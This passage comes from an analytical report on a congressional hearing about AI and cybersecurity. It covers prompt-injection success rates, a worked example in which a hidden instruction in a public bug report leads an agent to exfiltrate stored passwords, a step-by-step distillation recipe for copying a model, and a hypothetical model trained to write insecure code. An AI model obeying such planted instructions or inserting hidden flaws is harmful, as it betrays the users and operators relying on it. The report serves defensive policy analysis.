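Meserole said that failures of the model and the harness are hard to predict, while the environment and the tools can have fixed limits. Prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.6 varied widely by setting. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Even with safeguards, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time.

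Newer models resist prompt injection better, but some attacks still succeed. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces test results in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2% of the time against Opus 5 and 20% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If the lower rate held in practice, an attacker who made 15 attempts on each of 1,000 agents would expect to hijack about 20.

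Meserole also warned about agents that can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world, a combination he called the "lethal trifecta". Suppose the remote-access company lets an agent answer bug reports from the public. An attacker files a report with a hidden instruction to collect the passwords stored in the project and send them to a certain address. The agent reads the report and follows the instruction. The theft would fail if the agent lacked any one of the three capabilities.

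He suggested that for riskier uses no single agent should have all three, and acknowledged that this makes agents less useful. This limit is especially hard to apply to coding, because an agent normally needs the company's code, reads material written by strangers and downloads components from the internet. Splitting the work between two agents helps only if the one that reads the bug reports cannot pass the hidden instruction to the one that holds the passwords.

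Blocking most internet access is often the simplest solution. Joyce similarly recommended keeping agents in separate environments where they cannot contact untrusted networks or give themselves more permissions. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch the projects' original source code in half of its attempts, but failed every time because the researchers had cut off the network. The agent could still do its task. But even without network access, a hijacked agent could write a deliberate flaw into the product, which would reach every customer, so someone also has to check its code.

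### Guardrails for federal AI coding

Cable wanted guardrails for federal AI coding that would "prevent entire classes of vulnerabilities from being introduced". He did not define "guardrail", which could mean a written instruction to the agent, a scanner that reviews its code or a technical control that the agent cannot override.

*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares security rules that developers write in Claude Code's instruction file with the tool's built-in controls, such as permissions and restricted environments. The choice between them makes a large difference because the built-in controls apply even when the model does not follow a written rule.

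Guidance alone doesn't meet Cable's own standard, because a 60% reduction leaves 40% of the flaws. Memory-safe languages come much closer to meeting it for memory errors. For SQL injection, an agency could require database software that always keeps a user's text separate from commands, and automatically reject any code that bypasses it. These measures work equally well on code that people write, so there is little reason to limit the requirement to AI-written code.

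Congress could reasonably require such controls for new federal software, along with limits on what agents can access and a security review before code goes into use. Even having agents review their own code would probably catch many flaws, since agents found 70% of them when Sun and colleagues asked them to do this. But self-review would be a poor substitute for an independent check, because the agents missed the other 30% and the researchers did not report the number of false alarms.

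The evidence does not justify requiring agencies to buy guidance products like Corridor's. It would be better to require a result, such as code that withstands attacks an independent team keeps secret and updates, and let contractors decide how to achieve it. Agencies could test guidance products on some projects first and publish how many flaws the code has with and without them.

For agencies with a lot of old software, enabling AI coding quickly is the riskier part of the proposal. Sun and colleagues recommend fixing existing flaws before giving AI agents new work, because the agents may copy them. An agency that lacks the staff to do this could start by using agents for small, separate programs, where the nearby code made much less difference.

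## Account logs and release dates: copied models and Chinese open models

The American company Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to a CNBC story that Slashdot reposted in July 2026. At the hearing, Ogles asked whether companies should check where a model comes from as carefully as they check other software.

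Meserole preferred to start with how foreign companies develop such models. He testified that adversarial distillation lets them copy the abilities of American models, and that no effort to secure critical infrastructure would be effective without a parallel effort against distillation. Cable thought trying to restrict what models can do was "generally futile".

### How one model learns from another

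In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). A company that wanted to copy some of Claude's skill at finding flaws could go about it like this:

1. Write thousands of prompts that call for the skill. One might contain the code of the water utility's remote-access program and ask for any security mistakes, with the reasoning set out step by step.
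2. Send the prompts to Claude through many accounts and store the answers.
3. Throw out refusals and any answers that turn out to be wrong.
4. Train the student to predict the stored answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

The fourth step adjusts the student to reduce this quantity:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the stored answers, and p(tᵢ) is the probability that the student gave to the token Claude wrote, given the prompt and the answer so far. The loss would be zero if the student gave every token a probability of 1. To predict explanations of many different programs, the student has to learn some of the method behind those explanations, which it can then apply to programs outside the training data.

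A company can also use the teacher model to grade answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. Training can then reward the student model for answers that score well, even if Claude never wrote an answer for it to copy.

Most of the teacher's safeguards do not transfer to the student. Some are separate programs that screen prompts and answers, or staff who close suspicious accounts, and training on the stored answers copies neither. Claude's training to refuse dangerous requests would appear in those answers only as refusals, which are rare among responses to ordinary coding prompts and easy to delete. The student's developer can add its own safeguards.

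However, anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, including one that a Chinese company developed without copying. The danger that distillation adds therefore depends mainly on how much stronger it makes such models and how much sooner they come out.

### What the three companies reported

Meserole cited three reports from February 2026. The most detailed was from Anthropic, which said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

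| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence for who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers that avoid censored topics | Request data traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, operating a computer, vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

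That comes to about 700 exchanges per account, as many as a busy programmer might have in a month. Anthropic therefore had to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and tens of thousands of near-identical prompts. It also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies confirmed that they had seen the same activity.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Anthropic did not explain how it separated the two when it counted exchanges, so the totals may be less exact than they look.

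Google reported one set of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its reasoning, according to TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts*. Google blamed "commercially motivated" actors. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) noted that Google was in effect assessing threats to its own products, and called its description of the practice as intellectual property theft "somewhat loaded".

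OpenAI made its accusation in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. It wrote that it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees getting around its access limits through third-party services that hid where requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect American models' outputs automatically. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond, according to a Reuters report in The News, *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025.

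Outsiders could check very little of this. The internet addresses, payment records and prompts are private. Anthropic shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities but did not publish them. DeepSeek's own paper on R1 described using external data to improve the model, as Mahmood (2026) told the Select Committee in April. That is consistent with distillation, but the data could also have come from other sources.

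The accusation has gained support since the hearing. On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on the practice, naming Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as Anthropic's original three. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies do not sell AI models and can gather their own intelligence, so the advisory somewhat strengthens the companies' claims, though it may have relied partly on the same logs.

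China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted a spokesperson who said distillation is a common practice that American companies use too. American companies do commonly use it, and Anthropic had written that AI companies routinely distil their own models. But this does not answer the charge that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to get around a ban. Fortune (2026) described a real dispute over where standard practice ends and theft begins, which a breach of a company's terms of service does not settle.

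### Did copying close the gap?

Meserole told Fong that foreign models used to match American ones 12 to 18 months after release, and that the gap had "collapsed" to four to six months. He said a large network of services for distilling American models had grown up over the same period, and he did not think the two developments were "unrelated".

He gave no source for either figure. Cable's written testimony gives some support to the second, since it put the Chinese models Kimi and Qwen level with frontier models released three to six months earlier. Cable cited a public coding leaderboard, so his figure does not depend on the Forum's members, but it covers only coding. In his spoken answer to Magaziner, he gave a shorter gap of "a couple months". Nobody at the hearing offered evidence for the earlier gap of 12 to 18 months, so it is unclear how much the gap has shrunk.

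Benchmarks may also overstate how close copied models are to the originals. In an April memo reported by ASIS International, White House official Michael Kratsios warned that distillation could produce models that appear to match American ones on select benchmarks. A model trained on another model's coding answers could do well on a coding leaderboard and much worse on tasks those answers didn't cover.

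A gap in months can also shrink while the gap in ability stays the same. If everyone's progress doubled in pace and foreign models stayed equally far behind in ability, a lag of 12 to 18 months would become 6 to 9. METR's main estimate of the recent speed-up was about a doubling. At the top of its range, a tripling, the lag would become four to six months, which matches Meserole's figure. Distillation may still have contributed, because foreign developers would also have had to speed up, and copying may have helped them.

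Several other things may also help explain Chinese companies' progress. Researchers in the US and China publish methods that anyone can use, and a Chinese company can start from another's open weights. Chinese companies also have skilled engineers and a strong reason to get more out of each chip, because US export controls limit how many they can buy. Just Security published an argument that China's gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone", which implies that engineering contributed.

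No one has published an estimate of how much distillation contributed to the Chinese companies' advances. Anthropic wrote that the advances depended on it "in significant part", and the three US agencies called it the core of the companies' strategy. In October, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reported that Anthropic now attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies, but that the disclosures still did not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

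If each exchange that Anthropic counted produced 2,000 tokens, MiniMax would have collected 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek 300 million. Developers first train large models on trillions of tokens of general text, so even MiniMax's tokens would be a small part of the total. But developers can use such answers in the later stages of training, where far fewer good examples teach a model to write code or use tools. On these figures, distillation could plausibly have helped MiniMax a good deal. Anthropic attributed only about 1% of the exchanges to DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, although DeepSeek may have taken more from OpenAI.

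MiniMax's behaviour is better evidence that the copying was useful. Anthropic caught the campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours, which a company would be unlikely to do if the answers had little value.

Mythos could provide a better test of Meserole's inference. Only a couple of hundred approved organisations can use it, so it is much harder to copy than a model on general sale. If distillation explains most of the short gap, Chinese developers should take noticeably longer to match Mythos than to match models that anyone can buy. Some time after the hearing, the newsletter Resilient Cyber relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese AI had matched Anthropic on specific cybersecurity benchmarks. This is only weak evidence against Meserole's inference, because many of those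 benchmarks no longer distinguish between strong models.

It seems likely that distillation has helped Chinese companies catch up, but the evidence does not show that it was the main reason.

### Is it futile to restrict copying?

Even a delay of a few months gives defenders some benefit, which Cable's "generally futile" does not account for. If maintainers took 360 days on average to fix a flaw, as in the earlier example of slow repairs, they would have fixed about 34% of a batch of reported flaws after five months and about 71% after 15. If Meserole's figures are right, the shrinking lead has therefore roughly halved the number of repairs defenders can make before a comparable foreign model appears.

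Meserole overstated his case too. A memory-safe version of the utility's remote-access program would prevent a buffer overflow whichever model the intruder used. Joyce's evidence also suggests that criminals can do a lot of damage with older models in a good harness, and they would still have those models if distillation stopped.

Cable's claim about how hard copying is to stop is better supported. The three agencies describe companies that spread their requests over several cloud providers and resellers, switch automatically when one route closes, and share premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop but that Chinese companies could still buy other people's conversations with a model. The sellers may be ordinary customers,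 whose accounts would show none of the patterns that Anthropic looks for.

Copying can still be made slower and more expensive. According to Hendrix's transcript, Joyce said that in January Google took down IPIDEA, a network that disguises traffic by sending it through home internet connections. She said this disrupted more than 500 groups, which had used the network for distillation and to hide other attacks. She did not say how many groups found another route.

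### Antitrust limits on cooperation

A company that sees only its own accounts may miss a campaign spread across several companies. Meserole said the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach" to antitrust law even when its members discussed how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. In his written testimony, he asked for clear guidance on what companies may share.

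Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If Anthropic tells OpenAI which internet addresses a fraudulent network uses, customers are unlikely to suffer. An agreement that neither company will serve a certain reseller is riskier, because competitors could use the same kind of agreement to shut out a rival or keep prices up. In February Anthropic was already sharing indicators with other AI companies, so the law had not prevented all cooperation. The uncertainty Meserole described is mostly about what companies may agree to do with the information.

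In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported a proposed bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Miller, a lawyer at V&E, was less convinced that a waiver was needed. He argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already had several ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of legal protection.

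By then AI companies were also asking for an antitrust exemption that would let them agree to limit or slow AI development. Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted their sincerity in September, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported.

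Neither objection was about distillation, but the larger request may have made officials more suspicious of the smaller one. It would be sensible to consider the two separately. The antitrust agencies could say that companies may exchange technical signs of fraudulent accounts but may not share prices or agree on which customers to serve. That would permit most of the sharing Meserole needs for detection without giving his members a general exemption.

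### Chip sales

Magaziner thought Congress was overlooking a simpler measure, ending sales of advanced AI chips to China. He said he had asked every cybersecurity panel for more than a year whether the sales were a good idea, and that no expert had ever said yes. On June 4 he changed the subject before the four witnesses could answer, so we can infer little about their views from their silence.

Anthropic, which has long supported export controls, argued in February that distillation makes them more important, because a company needs advanced chips to copy a model on a large scale and to train the student model. Anthropic also wrote that distillation undermines the controls by giving Chinese companies another way to catch up. Both can be true, since copying may reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability while a shortage of chips still limits how far a company can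 get. Unlike measures against distillation, chip controls would also slow down a Chinese developer that copied nothing.

Magaziner had in mind a Republican-led bill that would stop the sales. In June it had passed in committee but had not reached the House floor, and he suggested using a discharge procedure to force a vote. The Chip Security Act would help against smuggling, but it would not stop sales that the administration had approved. A sponsor explained at a 2025 hearing that it would require advanced chips to verify their location and companies to alert the government when they detect diversion (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

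### Dependence on Chinese models

Ogles's larger worry was that the world would build on Chinese models because they are cheap, capable and free to download. In the opening statement that the House Homeland Security Committee published, he warned of "embedded censorship" and "uncertain security".

Some evidence supports both the popularity and the censorship. Resilient Cyber reported that Chinese models had come to handle more than 60% of the tokens on the largest neutral router, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. The figure doesn't cover people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, and router customers are probably more sensitive to price than most. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to write acceptable alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid such subjects.

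Fong asked what leverage China would gain if other countries came to depend on its models. Joyce replied that such leverage would be intolerable and mentioned Chinese hackers already inside American infrastructure, but she did not explain how the leverage would work. An open-weight model gives its developer less control than many other technologies do. For example, Moonshot can't switch off a copy of Kimi that runs on a hospital's own computers. But it could stop releasing new versions, or train a model to write subtly insecure code in certain circumstances, which the hospital would find very hard to detect.

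Guariglia wanted lawmakers to think about American models "in the same vein". Without stronger privacy and surveillance laws, he said, models from either country could threaten civil liberties. Applied strictly, his test could favour Kimi over a closed American model, which Ogles would not like. A hospital that uses a closed American model normally sends its text to the developer or a cloud company. If it ran Kimi on its own computers, it would not have to send patient records to anyone. But privacy is only one consideration, and a hospital might reasonably use Kimi to summarise notes but not to write software.

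In April, chairmen Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China opened a joint investigation into the adoption of Chinese models, according to the Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026). The investigation was still under way in July, when a committee aide told CNBC that it was also examining whether the United States had a good enough strategy for open-weight models.

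The restrictions the administration has considered include a ban on federal purchases of Chinese models, a rule that American companies hosting them must guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches, and use of the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would in effect cut off access without a licence. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* described the question as "far from resolved" after the White House left open models out of its scheme for testing new models. A purchasing ban could keep Chinese models out of federal agencies and their contractors, but it would not affect the choices of developers in Africa or South America, which also worried Ogles.

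### American open-weight models

Cable proposed that the United States offer something better. He told the subcommittee that there were "no frontier open weight models from the United States" and asked the government to fund some.

Whether that was true in June depends on what "frontier" means. By EFF's strict definition, China had none either, because Cable said Kimi and Qwen only matched models from three to six months earlier. Kimi and Qwen would probably have met the Forum's looser definition, and an American open-weight model might have too. Cable's underlying point was that the best open-weight models were Chinese and that those from Meta and OpenAI had become outdated. Cursor's choice of Kimi is consistent with that, and Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly told Axios that there was "a huge overlap" between the best open-source models and the best Chinese ones.

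The government has since moved some way towards Cable's position. In August, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted American open-source AI to become a leading choice worldwide, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

Cable wanted public money as well as encouragement. His written testimony called two non-profit projects promising, Marin and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo, and described a partnership between the National Science Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA as a step in the right direction. Ogles had said that Chinese models were cheap and good enough for most of what an ordinary developer or business needs. An American model that was also cheap and good enough could compete for those users, so it might not have to reach the frontier to be useful.

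## History and law: secret flaws and surveillance

Guariglia wanted lawmakers to judge American and Chinese models by the same test because he was also worried about what the US government does with software and data. He told the subcommittee that intelligence agencies weaken the country's defences by keeping vulnerabilities secret, and that AI removes a practical limit on how many people they can watch. He wanted new restrictions on the agencies, but not government control over which models companies may release.

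### The argument against keeping flaws secret

In his written testimony, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) sometimes find a vulnerability and keep it secret so that they can spy with it.
2. Other people often find the same vulnerability independently.
3. AI makes searching cheaper, so this will happen more often.
4. A secret flaw will therefore be worth less to the agency, and a prompt fix will be worth more to everyone else.
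5. The government should commit itself fully to disclosing flaws and helping to fix them.

No one disputes the first step, because the government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to keep secret. The argument depends mostly on the second step, which the two cases Guariglia gave do not support.

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the Windows file-sharing service. The agency had reportedly used it for more than five years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it and published it in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world and disrupted hospitals in England. The destructive NotPetya malware also used it in June. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya. Neither attacker needed to discover the flaw, because the exploit was already public.

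EpMe, another NSA exploit, gave full control of a Windows computer to a program already running on it. The Chinese hacking group APT31 had a near-copy called Jian. In 2021 the security company Check Point concluded that APT31 had built Jian from the NSA's code. The group may have captured the code when the NSA used the tool against a Chinese target. The headline of the Wired article that Guariglia cited, "China Hijacked an NSA Hacking Tool in 2014", describes capture rather than rediscovery.

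Both cases support a different argument, that an agency may lose control of a tool it keeps. That risk depends on how well the agency guards the tool and how often it uses the tool against capable opponents, and it would exist even if nobody else were searching for flaws. The risk is still a good reason to disclose flaws, and EternalBlue shows how large the damage can be.

EternalBlue also shows the limits of disclosure. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, two months before WannaCry, and the ransomware spread through computers that had not installed it. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier, many more of those computers would probably have been safe, but those that nobody ever updated would still have been vulnerable.

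### How often others find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure rediscovery. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined about 200 exploits that a private group had kept secret. It estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year, and that a flaw stays secret for 6.9 years on average. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in Firefox, Chrome, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and found that 15 to 20% of them had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

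The results differ partly because the studies counted different things. RAND could count a flaw as rediscovered only after someone disclosed it, so its rate is a minimum that leaves out any flaws another spy agency had found and kept secret. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports in popular software, where many researchers compete for rewards and often use similar tools. The flaws they studied were probably easier to find than those a skilled group would choose to keep. An intelligence agency's collection is probably closer to RAND's sample, although it may well include flaws in browsers and phones.

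The more people search for a flaw, the more likely it is that someone will find it. If each of k searchers independently has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw in a year, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.99^k.

| Searchers | Chance that someone finds the flaw within a year | Time until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 14 years |
| 20 | 18% | 3.4 years |
| 100 | 63% | 8 months |

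RAND's rate corresponds to about six such searchers, and Herr and colleagues' rate to between 16 and 22. If AI raised the number of capable searchers from six to a hundred, a flaw that used to stay secret for years would usually stay secret for months.

Many of the new searchers are defenders, who will report the flaw. If 80 of the hundred would report it, the chance of an attacker finding it first within a year would be about 13%, not 63%. With five searchers, four of them defenders, that chance would be about 1%, so the danger still grows about thirteenfold when the number of searchers rises from five to a hundred.

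Searchers who use the same model are also not independent, because they tend to find and miss the same flaws. This can strengthen Guariglia's argument. If an agency uses a model that anyone can buy to find a flaw, other users of that model have much more than a 1% chance of finding it too. But if one of the agency's experts finds a flaw that no current model can find, AI has hardly changed the odds that someone else will find it.

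There is little direct evidence from AI tools yet. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that other people were finding some of what Claude found. Guariglia's third step is plausible, but nobody at the hearing offered a measurement.

### How the government decides what to disclose

The government makes these decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that finds a new flaw submits it to a board drawn from the intelligence agencies, the military, law enforcement and civilian departments such as Homeland Security and Commerce. The board considers how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and how useful it is for intelligence. Members vote if they can't agree. If they keep the flaw secret, they review it every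 year.

The charter has exceptions, such as for flaws an agency got under an agreement that forbids disclosure. It is also executive branch policy, so a president can change it without Congress.

The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That percentage does not show how serious the undisclosed flaws were, or how long the agency used the others before disclosing them. The government reported 39 disclosures for 2023. Ten of those flaws had been reviewed in an earlier year, so agencies had presumably kept them for a time. The government did not publish how many flaws it was still keeping.

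The case for keeping some flaws secret is serious. Secret flaws let agencies read the communications of hostile governments and terrorist groups, which may be impossible to get otherwise. Disclosing a flaw does not make China or Russia give up theirs, and if nobody else would have found it, disclosure protects nobody. A newer objection to disclosure is that, because of the repair backlog, one more report might wait a long time for a fix, and the patch gap would follow.

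AI weakens this case in one respect, because an agency that can find new flaws easily loses less by disclosing one. Before keeping a flaw, the agency could also run commercially available models against the same software, and disclose the flaw if any of them finds it. The evidence supports this strong presumption in favour of disclosure better than the absolute rule Guariglia asked for.

According to Hendrix's transcript, one of his main complaints about the executive order of June 2 was that it does not stop agencies from using early access to new models to hoard flaws. Early access would give an agency a short period in which few others could find the same flaws. Many people could find them once the model went on sale, so the case for disclosure would be strongest just before release.

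### Surveillance when analysis is cheap

Guariglia said that putting one person under surveillance used to take many hours of work, so the government had to choose whom to watch. Agencies can now collect or buy large amounts of data about people they do not suspect of anything, and AI can combine that data into a profile of someone's politics, religion, health and relationships. His example was a model that infers which mosque a person attends from website visits, social media activity and phone location. He argued that current law does little to limit this kind of analysis, so Congress should limit the data that agencies can get.

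In a hypothetical case where an analyst needs a day to compile a profile, at a cost of $400, profiles of a million people would cost $400 million. If a model could produce them for ten cents each, the total would fall to $100,000, and an agency would need little reason to include any particular person.

Errors would also increase. A model that wrongly linked one person in a thousand to a terrorist group would produce 1,000 false leads from a million profiles. Guariglia warned that officials may approve a model's conclusions without checking them, and that secrecy would keep the public from learning of the mistakes.

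He cited two examples of AI already in use: China's monitoring of dissent and American police centres that merge information from many sources. He gave no example of a US intelligence agency running a model on its stored communications. Classification could explain why, but as with Joyce's hidden zero-days, the same explanation could be given whether there were many cases or none. The argument about cost is strong enough to justify rules in advance, though it does not show that the abuse is happening.

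### Section 702 and data brokers

The authority he most wanted to change was Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that it let agencies target foreigners abroad without a court order for each one. A special court approved the general procedures once a year, and the government could then order communications companies to help. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target exchanges messages with an American, the agencies collect the American's side too. The FBI can then search for that American by name or email address without a warrant.

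Guariglia told Ogles that other intelligence agencies face some restrictions on looking at Americans' communications but that the FBI does not. He was right that the FBI needs no warrant, but the Congressional Research Service notes that Section 702 contained numerous limits on searches that applied specifically to the FBI.

The number of FBI searches for Americans has also fallen by 94%, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to the intelligence agencies' *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026). The agencies put the FBI's compliance with the rules at 98.9%, which would mean about 80 improper searches if that rate applied to all 7,413. However, the 2025 figure was about a third higher than the 5,518 searches in 2024. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reports the same figures for 2024 and 2025, drawn from an FBI letter to Congress.

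Guariglia proposed that federal agents should need a warrant both to search for an American and to read what they find. He also wanted prosecutors to tell defendants when evidence came from intelligence surveillance, so they could challenge it.

The agencies reply that Section 702 is too valuable to put at risk. According to Michigan Public (2026), the government says it contributes to over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. The agencies put its contribution to the FBI's technical reporting on cyber threats at 95%. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that losing or reducing the authority would increase the risk to American forces, according to Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*. An article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026) objected that the latest reform bills repackage proposals Congress rejected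 two years earlier. In April 2024, an amendment to require a warrant failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

One objection to requiring warrants is that it could block searches meant to help victims of hacking. If the FBI suspects that foreign hackers have broken into a water utility, it might search the collected messages for the utility's name in order to warn it. The utility has done nothing wrong, so the FBI might have no grounds for a warrant. The agencies counted 786 searches about victims. Congress could allow most of them through exceptions for emergencies and for victims who consent, though the FBI cannot ask for consent before it knows who the victim is.

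A warrant rule could also miss the use of AI that worries Guariglia. The rule would apply when an agent searches for a particular American, but a model used to summarise anything suspicious in all of a foreign target's messages might pick out Americans nobody had searched for. To cover this, Congress would have to write rules for automated analysis as well as searches.

Data brokers, which collect and resell personal information such as phone locations, are a simpler target. The government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a long record of someone's movements, but agencies have bought similar records without one. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop them from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House passed it 219 to 199 in 2024, but it did not become law. Guariglia thought the bill was more urgent now because the Office of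 the Director of National Intelligence was creating a single marketplace where agencies could buy such data.

The bill fits his argument about cost better than the warrant rule does, because a model can't analyse data that an agency doesn't have. It would also cover people who have never written to a foreign target, but it would not stop private companies from buying the same data and running the same analysis.

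### How Section 702 lapsed

Congress renewed Section 702 for two years in April 2024, then briefly extended it to June 12, 2026. The day after the hearing, Republicans who wanted changes helped block a renewal in the Senate, according to Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026). Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that the House failed to pass a short extension on June 11. Many members were angry that Trump had made Bill Pulte acting director of national intelligence, and CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026) had warned that this could cause the extension to fail. At the hearing, Ramirez had called Pulte a partisan loyalist with no national security experience.

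The law lapsed on June 12, but surveillance continued because the court had approved new procedures in March, and approvals already in force stay valid until they expire. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. After that, the government would generally have to show a court probable cause for each target, which would be impractical for hundreds of thousands of people.

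In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the authority. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) named Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, both Democrats, as supporters of restoring it before the new Congress takes office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, and noted that the incoming Democratic majority would probably want reforms. In a letter on November 12, EFF and more than 25 other groups opposed the plan and asked for a warrant requirement and an end to government purchases from data brokers. Negotiators had not settled the question by November 18.

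EFF argued in June that Congress should let Section 702 lapse if it would not require a warrant. Section 702 did lapse, but the FBI still does not need a warrant to search what the agencies have collected.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Guariglia used Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon as his example of what happens when Congress leaves these questions open. The company's terms for national security customers prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which follows the court's opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. In March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and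 the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a federal judge in California ruled in August that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation". On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, which lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quoted the majority as saying that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block authorised uses.

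On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Guariglia said the Pentagon was insisting on the technology for "exactly that purpose", meaning mass surveillance of Americans. The record shows that the department demanded all lawful uses, which does not prove it planned mass surveillance. In writing, he cited his own article as the source for the demand, but it was published in October 2025, months before Hegseth's order.

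His larger point holds despite these errors. If a contract allows any lawful use, an agency may do anything with Claude that the law allows, and the law allows agencies to buy location data in bulk. A company's refusal protects people only until the agency finds another supplier. Congress could make that protection permanent, whichever side wins in court.

### Liability for autonomous defence systems

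Guariglia could not tell Ramirez who would be responsible if an autonomous security system made a mistake at a city's water supply. He talked instead about how hard it would be for the public to find out what had happened. No special federal rule settles who would be responsible, but ordinary law partly does.

Suppose an AI agent mistakes a utility engineer's late-night login for an intrusion and locks everyone out of the pump controls. Water pressure drops, a resident falls ill from contaminated water, and a restaurant loses two days of business.

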